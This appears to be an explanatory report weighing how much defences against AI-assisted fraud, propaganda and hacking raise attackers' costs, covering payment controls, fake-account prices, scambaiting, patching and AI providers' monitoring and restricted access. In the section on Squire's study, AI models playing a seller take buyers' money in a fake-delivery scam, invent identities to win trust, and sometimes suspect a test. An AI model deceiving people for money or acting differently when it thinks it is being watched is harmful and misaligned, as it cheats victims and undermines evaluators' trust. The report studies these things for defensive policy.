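Criminals who sell counterfeit drugs and software through spam need a bank that will accept card payments for them. In 2011, researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments, web servers and internet domains involved. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers judged each possible intervention by what the criminals would have to pay to replace the lost bank, server or domain, plus the sales they would lose while looking for a new one.

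By that measure, domains were a poor target because criminals could buy many new ones for under a dollar each, even though one Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of those in use. By contrast, opening a merchant account directly with a bank took days or weeks. Even intermediaries that served high-risk customers needed at least five days and held back part of the takings in case of disputes.

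A follow-up study found that complaints to the card networks usually closed a seller's account within a month. When the researchers tried to buy from the same sellers again, 69 per cent of the next purchases after a complaint went through a different bank, compared with 45 per cent when an account had closed without a complaint. Slightly more purchases failed altogether after a complaint, 21 per cent compared with 18. So most sellers survived, but they lost time and sometimes over $1 million that the old bank had withheld. The complaints did the most damage to sellers of pirated software, because one manufacturer pursued every new account they opened.

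Some sellers asked new customers for photo identification to keep investigators out, and lost real customers as a result. One marketer who worked for them said only about a tenth of orders were now going through. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy describes payment processors that built systems to spot investigators' test purchases and shared blacklists with one another. AI could help investigators vary the identities they use, but they would still need a supply of genuine payment cards.

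Scammers who persuade victims to send a bank transfer or buy cryptocurrency don't need a merchant account, but they do need mules or launderers, and they have to move the money before anyone stops it. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, settles transfers within seconds and can't reverse them. A victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left, but *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that these requests recovered only 9 per cent of the money in accepted claims in 2025. In one case, mules passed the money on within two to four minutes, and a fraud ring moved 863,000 reais through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

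A bank therefore has to act before the payment leaves. Brazilian rules let it hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, and the transfer then goes ahead unless an analyst has refused it. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated this system. Matching analysts' shifts to when alerts arrived cut the share of alerts that expired without review from 52 to 2 per cent, with no extra working hours. A moderately accurate scoring program reduced the amount stolen by about a quarter compared with no checks.

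If a quarter less money gets through, a criminal needs a third more attempts to make the same amount. AI can write the extra messages for almost nothing, but the criminal also has to find more money mules. The simulation assumed that every bank used the same rules, and Zeimarani and colleagues consider its estimates of prevented losses optimistic. The simulation reproduced the 2025 recovery rate but not the results for early 2026, when banks were changing their procedures.

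Reimbursement rules affect scammers less directly, by making banks lose money when they let fraudulent payments through. This gives banks more reason to hold payments and close mule accounts. British victims now recover most eligible losses, whereas a US Senate investigation cited by Satyam and colleagues found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed scam victims only 12 per cent of the time in 2023. British losses still rose in 2025, though they might have risen further without the rules.

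Police and regulators can also close the markets where scammers hire launderers. The resulting delay is likely to hurt scammers more than any rise in fees. Even if a closure doubled a laundering fee of 3 per cent, the top of the range that Murray and colleagues give, a scammer who had stolen $1,000 would lose only another $30, whereas one who couldn't move money for a month would lose that month's takings. Analysts judging a closure should therefore find out how long scammers took to resume business elsewhere, as well as how many markets closed.

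### The price of a fake account

Most online platforms ask new users to confirm a code sent to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these confirmations to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index of their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of a confirmation in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

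A high price for accounts in one country only partly protects its citizens. A propagandist can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to post about an American election, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a campaign on those apps needs local numbers. In the month before national elections, account prices rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram, probably because of demand from influence campaigns. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram accounts.

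How long an account lasts matters as much as its price. Based on the earlier figures, an AI persona costs about 8 cents a day to run. The next table shows how quickly a platform would have to remove each of the persona's accounts for replacing them to cost more than running the model.

| Where the account is registered or used | Price of one confirmation | Lifespan at which the account costs as much as the model |
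|---|---|---|
| X, worldwide average | $0.10 | 1.25 days |
| WhatsApp, worldwide average | $1.02 | 13 days |
| Japan, average across platforms | $4.93 | 62 days |

A fake account on X that lasts a month adds only a third of a cent to the daily cost of running a persona. To make propaganda expensive, X has to find fake accounts within hours or make new ones harder to open.

Researchers tested the first approach on Twitter more than a decade ago. They bought about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 merchants for about $5,000, or 4 cents each, and trained software to recognise others made from the same templates. After Twitter suspended the accounts the software found, 90 per cent of newly bought ones did not work on delivery, which raised the price of a working account to about 42 cents. This single purge had only a brief effect because the merchants adapted. Two weeks later, 50 per cent of new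 accounts did not work, and a working one cost about 8 cents.

Better checks on phone numbers may last longer. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's over 90 per cent. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the index could show whether prices rise once it takes effect.

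### Wasting scammers' time

Scambaiters pose as victims to keep scammers busy and find out where they want the money sent. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) automated this with a language model that plays 37 invented people, each with a consistent life story and AI-generated selfies. The software keeps their social media accounts active and waits for a scammer to make contact, while a person oversees the conversations. In one 28-day exchange, the scammer asked to move to WhatsApp on day five and wanted photos. After a week of small talk and hints about Bitcoin, the scammer checked which phone the "victim" owned and pressed them to install a trading app.

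That conversation would have cost a scam compound about $27 if a worker paid $29 a day was handling 30 conversations at once. At $0.10 per million tokens, an automated scammer could have kept it going for 56 cents. The defender would spend about as much to run the scambaiter's model.

Payment details are still worth collecting, because banks can use them to close mule accounts. Satyam and colleagues model a contest in which both sides use AI. The scammer doesn't know whether a contact is a victim or a bait, and uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate after every reply. For example, if the scammer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the contact is a victim, and then sees a sign twice as common among baits as among victims, the chance falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 54 per cent. The scammer can then continue, test the contact or give up. Giving up too early loses a payment, while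 carrying on too long may expose a mule account.

When 30 per cent of contacts are baits, the simulated scammer gains an average of 53 points from each victim and loses 32 to each bait. If those averages stayed the same, the scammer would stop gaining points overall once baits made up 62 per cent of contacts. But the scammer's behaviour changes as baits become more common, and the threshold in the model is 55 to 60 per cent. To reach 58 per cent, defenders would need 138 baits for every 100 real people contacted. At that ratio, the worker in Myanmar who targeted about 50,000 people in a month would also have had to encounter about 69,000 baits.

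Scambaiting, which wastes scammers' time, deters them less when automation makes their labour cheaper, but it can expose their mule accounts faster. In a model by Satyam and colleagues, cutting the scammer's cost per message by a factor of eight raised average earnings per conversation by 37 per cent. The scammer stopped abandoning doubtful contacts, and so revealed payment details to 32 per cent of baits instead of 22 per cent. The scammer's 50 mule accounts then ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758.

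A scammer who used automation to reach eight times as many people, with no more baits among them, earned about seven times as much in total before the mule accounts ran out. The accounts ran out first in every campaign that Satyam and colleagues simulated, but the model didn't let the scammer replace them. A real syndicate could buy more, so the value of scambaiting depends on how quickly banks act on the account details and how hard new mules are to find.

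Satyam and colleagues also conclude that defenders win if both sides improve at the same pace, but their comparison is uneven. In each of the improved cases, the baits score higher for resembling real victims than the scammer does for detecting baits, for example 0.75 against 0.5. If only the scammer improves, the share of baits that obtain payment details falls from 23 per cent to as little as 2 per cent. They present their thresholds as properties of the model, not as forecasts.

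### Charging computing time for email

An older proposal would have had the recipient's software accept an email only with proof that the sender's computer had solved a puzzle for that message. Someone who sends a few emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer who sends millions would need far more computers.

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes C seconds limits a computer to 86,400/C emails a day. Running that computer would cost a spammer about $1 a day. Laurie and Clayton estimated that advertisers might pay as much as 0.1 cents per email if spam became scarcer, and that spamming would then remain profitable unless the puzzle limited each machine to 2,000 emails a day, which requires a 43-second puzzle.

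Many spammers used other people's infected computers and paid for none of this. With a million such machines, keeping spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, by requiring a puzzle that took 346 seconds for each message. That limit was only about four times the 60 or so messages a day that the average legitimate computer sent, and some sent far more. In records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the limits would have obstructed 5 to 13 per cent of legitimate senders during their busy hours.

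The scheme would do even less against personalised phishing. On a machine that costs $1 a day, a 346-second puzzle adds 0.4 cents to an email that already costs 3 cents to write with AI. This would raise the break-even target value by about 13 per cent. A newsletter with 10,000 subscribers would need 40 days of computing per issue unless it was exempt. Other researchers later proposed giving easier puzzles to senders with a good reputation. Most of the protection then comes from reputation, because an attacker can't easily buy more of it. Laurie and Clayton had expected such combinations to be complicated and fragile.

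### Patching, exposure and safer code

Installing security fixes faster shortens the useful life of each exploit, so attackers need new ones more often. AI can write some exploits for a third of what a specialist charges, or less. Attackers can therefore afford to replace exploits more often, and defenders have to patch faster to impose the same cost.

Patching quickly still reduces exposure when attackers start using a flaw before the fix comes out. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that they start an average of seven days before. At that average, a company that installs the fix five days after its release, instead of 45, is exposed for 12 days instead of 52. Attackers also exploit many flaws only after the fix appears, often by comparing the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. A company that patches quickly enough avoids those attacks altogether.

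CERT-EU advises fixing critical flaws in internet-facing systems within days. If that isn't possible, a company can set up a filter in front of the vulnerable system, sometimes within hours, to block traffic that could trigger the flaw. This gives the company more time to fix the flaw, though an attacker may find another way to trigger it.

Reducing exposure means removing old systems and disconnecting those that don't need to be online. It is the first of CERT-EU's recommendations, and it does well on the test because attackers can't use a flaw they can't reach, however little it cost to find. It might have prevented the breach at Equifax, which overlooked one old application when it installed a fix. But a company can't disconnect the services its customers use, and attackers who find nothing exposed may try its employees or suppliers instead.

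Memory-safe programming languages prevent a program from reading or writing memory that it shouldn't, which would stop most memory faults like those that Claude found in Firefox. This defence doesn't weaken when AI makes it cheaper to search for flaws, because the flaws aren't there to find. But it would not have stopped the first criminal zero-day that Google linked to AI, which exploited a contradiction in a program's login rules. Rewriting a large program can also take years, so memory-safe languages are easiest to adopt for new code.

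Software makers have had little reason to pay for this work because their customers bear most of the harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may change that. Makers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since September 2026 and must meet its full security requirements by December 2027.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Cost it imposes on attackers | Evidence | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
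| Text filters and spotting bad grammar | Writing, which AI has made cheap | Filter flagged 1 of 3,949 phishing emails | Vary the wording with AI |
| Awareness training | More attempts per success; blocked domains if staff report emails | About 10% clicked despite a warning; no unwarned group | Send fewer, better-aimed emails |
| CAPTCHAs | Solving a puzzle, usually once per account | Models solved 97–100% of test puzzles (Maleki and colleagues) | Automate the solving |
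| Passkeys | Stolen passwords lose their value | Attacks need substantial effort (Berladskyy and Aßmuth) | Target account recovery, or persuade victims to pay |
| Call-back checks and two approvers | A second deception | Worked example only | Exploit staff who skip the check |
| Closing merchant accounts | Lost sales, delays and money held back by banks | 69% of next purchases used a new bank after a complaint | Change banks; filter out test purchases |
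| Holding suspicious payments | More attempts and mules for the same takings | About a quarter less stolen in simulation (Zeimarani and colleagues) | Coach victims to reassure the bank |
| Reimbursement rules | None directly; banks have more reason to act | British victims recovered 88% of eligible losses, but losses still rose | Move to countries or payment methods without them |
| Phone checks on new accounts | Phone numbers and SIM cards | $4.93 in Japan, $0.10 in Britain (University of Cambridge) | Register accounts in cheaper countries |
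| Scambaiting | Mule accounts, and time if people do the talking | Unprofitable at 55–60% baits in a model (Satyam and colleagues) | Automate conversations and contact more people |
| Computing puzzles for email | Computer time | Would obstruct 5–13% of legitimate senders (Laurie and Clayton) | Use infected computers |
| Faster patching | More frequent replacement of exploits | Exposure falls from 52 to 12 days in the example | Attack before the fix appears |
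| Reduced exposure | Finding another way in | Recommended by CERT-EU; no measured effect | Target employees or suppliers |
| Memory-safe code | Finding a different kind of flaw | Would prevent most errors like those found in Firefox | Look for errors in a program's logic |

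## What controls on AI models add to an attacker's costs

Companies that provide AI models can also raise an attacker's costs. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use it, close accounts, check identities or offer their strongest models only to selected organisations. None of these controls can add more to an attacker's costs than switching to the next-best alternative would, which may be another company's model, an open-weight model or a person.

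### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Musser puts a price on monitoring and account closure in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Suppose a provider has a chance λ of detecting misuse each time a propagandist generates a draft. The provider then closes the account, and the propagandist pays P to replace it. If a share p of the drafts is usable, monitoring adds an average of

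λ × P / p

to the cost of each usable post. With Musser's estimates of wages and of the time it takes to replace an account, P averages $6.84. The following table applies that average to a campaign in which 75 per cent of drafts are usable.

| Chance of detection per draft | Average drafts per account | Added cost per usable post | Added cost for 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $0.001 | $9,000 |
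| 0.1% | 1,000 | $0.01 | $91,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $0.09 | $912,000 |
| 3.4% | 29 | $0.31 | $3.1 million |

At 2023 prices, a human-machine team saved about $0.31 per post, so a detection rate of 3.4 per cent cancels the saving. Beyond that rate, a propagandist would hire writers instead, and stricter monitoring would not raise their costs any further. In nearly all of the 10,000 combinations of inputs that Musser tried, detection below about 0.1 per cent made little difference, and detection of 10 per cent removed the reason to use AI.

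Identity checks raise P, which has the same effect as raising λ by the same factor. If a check made each replacement account cost $100, the provider would need to detect only one draft in 430 to cancel the saving. But identity checks don't stop attackers who use stolen access, as the French-speaking activist did.

These results assume that human writers are the only alternative to the hosted model. Suppose an open-weight model produces usable drafts 90 per cent as often as the hosted one. A propagandist who switches to it needs 11 per cent more drafts for the same number of posts. Generating and reviewing the drafts for 10 million posts costs about $1.3 million with the hosted model, so switching adds about $144,000. Monitoring by the hosted model's provider can't add more than that, because the propagandist would switch once the provider detected about 0.16 per cent of drafts. Musser puts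 the maximum at under $250,000 if both models' drafts are usable more than half the time. Without an open-weight alternative, monitoring could add as much as about $3.5 million.

A propagandist might also have to spend $600 on improving the open-weight model, which Musser estimated would be worthwhile for campaigns of more than about 250,000 posts. Small models running on a laptop can already maintain a political persona. If software could also review the drafts, both the extra 11 per cent and the provider's monitoring would add almost nothing to the propagandist's costs.

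### Why filters miss romance scams

Monitoring works only if the provider can recognise misuse. The researchers who ran the week-long romance-scam trial also tested moderation filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta on several kinds of invented dialogue, with 250 dialogues of each kind. Each filter checked one message at a time, and the researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

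Meta's filter flagged 98 per cent of tax scams and 76 per cent of online-shopping scams, but only 2 per cent of romance scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 19 per cent of romance scams, the most of the three filters, but none of the three correctly identified a romance scam. OpenAI's filter flagged them for the wrong reasons, in one case classing an affectionate joke as harassment.

Tax scams involve threats, but a romance scammer's messages can read like a real friend's, asking how the victim's day went. The request for money comes later, usually from senior staff, so the model may never process it. OpenAI's and Google's filters were also designed mainly to catch abusive language, not fraud. The researchers recommend analysing whole conversations for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. A provider could also compare conversations, since a hundred romantic exchanges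 from one account are suspicious even if every message is harmless.

A better detector could make the model as expensive as a captive worker by catching under 1 per cent of its messages. Captive labour at $15 for a 16-hour day costs about 94 cents an hour, so an hour and a quarter spent replacing an account costs $1.17. A model that costs $0.60 and writes 1,500 replies a day stays cheaper than the worker until the provider closes about 12 accounts a day, or one for every 120 or so replies. The filters in the test would not have come close to that rate.

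### Whether models will run a scam

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether ten current models would run a whole scam conversation when given ordinary instructions. Each model played a Facebook Marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or for $35 in advance and the rest on delivery. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives.

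The same model played four versions of the buyer. The credulous buyer needed only to know where to send the money. The "progressive" buyer also wanted a delivery date and consistent terms. The cautious buyer wanted something that reduced the risk, such as paying half later. The guarded buyer wanted evidence of a real person who could be found again. Each model had 30 conversations with each version, for a total of 1,200.

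| Simulated buyer | Model refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 45 | 227 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Progressive | 40 | 227 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Cautious | 47 | 233 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Guarded | 64 | 50 | 112 | 74 | 0 |

The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61 per cent), typically by the third turn. Running both sides of every conversation cost at most $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment, and a scammer would pay for only the seller's side. Some sellers persuaded the guarded buyer by inventing a name and phone number, so details given in a chat are not proof of identity.

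Grok 4.7 refused all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only seven conversations, but in 88 it agreed to payment on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused. Both took money from most of the easier buyers but almost always agreed to payment on delivery with the guarded buyer. Buyers kept their money in 463 conversations, and only 133 of those were refusals. Squire therefore argues that safety tests should record what happens to the other person's money as well as how often a model refuses.

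The model acting as the seller didn't always stop when it identified the scam. In 472 conversations, its reasoning or messages treated the exchange as a possible scam, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In those 133, the model tended to reason about whether it was being honest, for example by asserting that it would deliver the furniture, rather than about what the buyer could lose.

The experiment measured whether the models would run the scam, not how many real people would fall for it. Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. Each model played both buyer and seller, so a model that was more suspicious as a buyer would also have looked safer as a seller. In 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, the seller suspected a test, which may have made those models look safer than they are.

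A scammer needs only one model that complies, so the average of 61 per cent matters less than the several models that almost never refused. The four cheapest cost under half a cent per payment. Grok's refusals would therefore add almost nothing to a scammer's costs, because the scammer could switch to another model.

A real scam also needs a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. An American phone confirmation costs about $0.26 per account. If the marketplace closes each account after ten conversations, the confirmation adds 2.6 cents per conversation, which is more than the 1.5 cents it cost to generate both sides of the average simulated conversation.

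### Restricted access to the strongest models

Attackers have fewer alternatives when they want the best models for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would get access, most of which provide critical infrastructure. A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The US government then used export controls to suspend access to both models, but later lifted the controls.

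Anthropic still divides access in this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Mythos is the same model as the public Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and is available only to vetted organisations. The company keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. Applicants have to prove who they are, describe their security work and meet security requirements. Individuals can get only the lowest level, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review organisations for the highest. Anthropic may turn down an organisation that could pass the capabilities on to others, and it can withdraw access later.

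Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was shifting its emphasis from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI now has two levels of access for security work, and individuals can apply only for the lower one. Organisations at the higher level need separate approval to use its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model, and no customer may resell access.

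Vetting makes losing an account much more expensive. If an attacker gets a working exploit before the provider closes an ordinary account, detection costs them only about $6.84. In the earlier Linux example, AI saved at least $8,000 per exploit over hiring a specialist, so even certain detection would barely reduce the saving. If vetted access would cost $100,000 to replace, an 8 per cent chance of detection per exploit would cancel an $8,000 saving. An attacker might instead steal access from an approved organisation. Anthropic is trying to prevent this by requiring customers at the lowest level to adopt phishing-resistant login by 15 December 2026.

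Restricting access also leaves out many defenders. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Only about 200 organisations were in its programme at the time.

### How long the restriction helps

Restricted release protects people only until a comparable open-weight model appears. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this delay with tests of individual skills and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *How far behind are open models* give other estimates.

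| Comparison | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General ability, public tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 4 to 6 months |
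| General ability, private tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 8 to 10 months |

Open-weight models may do better on public tests because developers can train for them, so the shorter estimates could understate how far behind those models are. AISI also warns that its result does not show how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the delay stayed at six to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview in October or November. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months.

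Open-weight models may catch up with proprietary ones sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports tests by Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops GLM. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at finding and confirming vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. It scored 54.4 per cent at building exploits, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5. In another evaluation, by American and British government institutes, the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

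Attackers don't need the best model for every job. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per exploit. Restricting access to Mythos does not prevent such attacks.

A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, so Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for roughly two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the largest open-weight models need powerful hardware, so many attackers would have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model, and that company could close their accounts.

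The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. At the pace of the first seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers would fix about 280 serious flaws in six months, just over half of the 530 that Anthropic had reported by late May. Funding maintainers could therefore protect more people than extending the restriction by another month or two.

### Controlling models or controlling platforms and payments

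Imperfect controls can still hinder attackers, because many of them, including scam-compound workers, have relied on hosted models. Attackers who lose a hosted account lose time or have to use something worse. Monitoring also gives providers evidence to share, as when Anthropic published technical traces of several attacks. Any flaw that defenders fix before attackers get a comparable model stays fixed.

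The evidence that bans reduce harm is weaker. Anthropic banned 832 accounts, which shows that it caught many attackers, but not how many of them opened new accounts or switched to another model. OpenAI banned accounts linked to scam software only after the software's buyers had stolen large sums.

Controls on hosted models don't affect an attacker who can use a small open-weight one, as the Braunschweig researchers did for their phishing emails. Payment controls and checks on social media accounts work whichever model wrote the messages. Suppose a propagandist needs 10 million posts and each fake account lasts for 25 posts. The campaign would then need 400,000 accounts. Twitter's purge briefly raised the price of a working account from 4 cents to 42 cents, which would add $152,000 to the campaign's cost. That is slightly more than the $144,000 that perfect monitoring of a hosted model could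 add if an open-weight model were 90 per cent as good.

Further effort against fraud and propaganda would therefore probably do more good on platforms and payments than on restricting models. Restricting models makes more sense for software vulnerabilities, because the best models are still better than others at building exploits, and a few months can be enough to fix many flaws.

Governments could try to close the gap by regulating open-weight models too. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly don't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Regulating these models could hurt defenders, since the AI model host Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during a breach. The rules would also come too late to stop most scams and phishing, because criminals can keep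 using the models they already downloaded.
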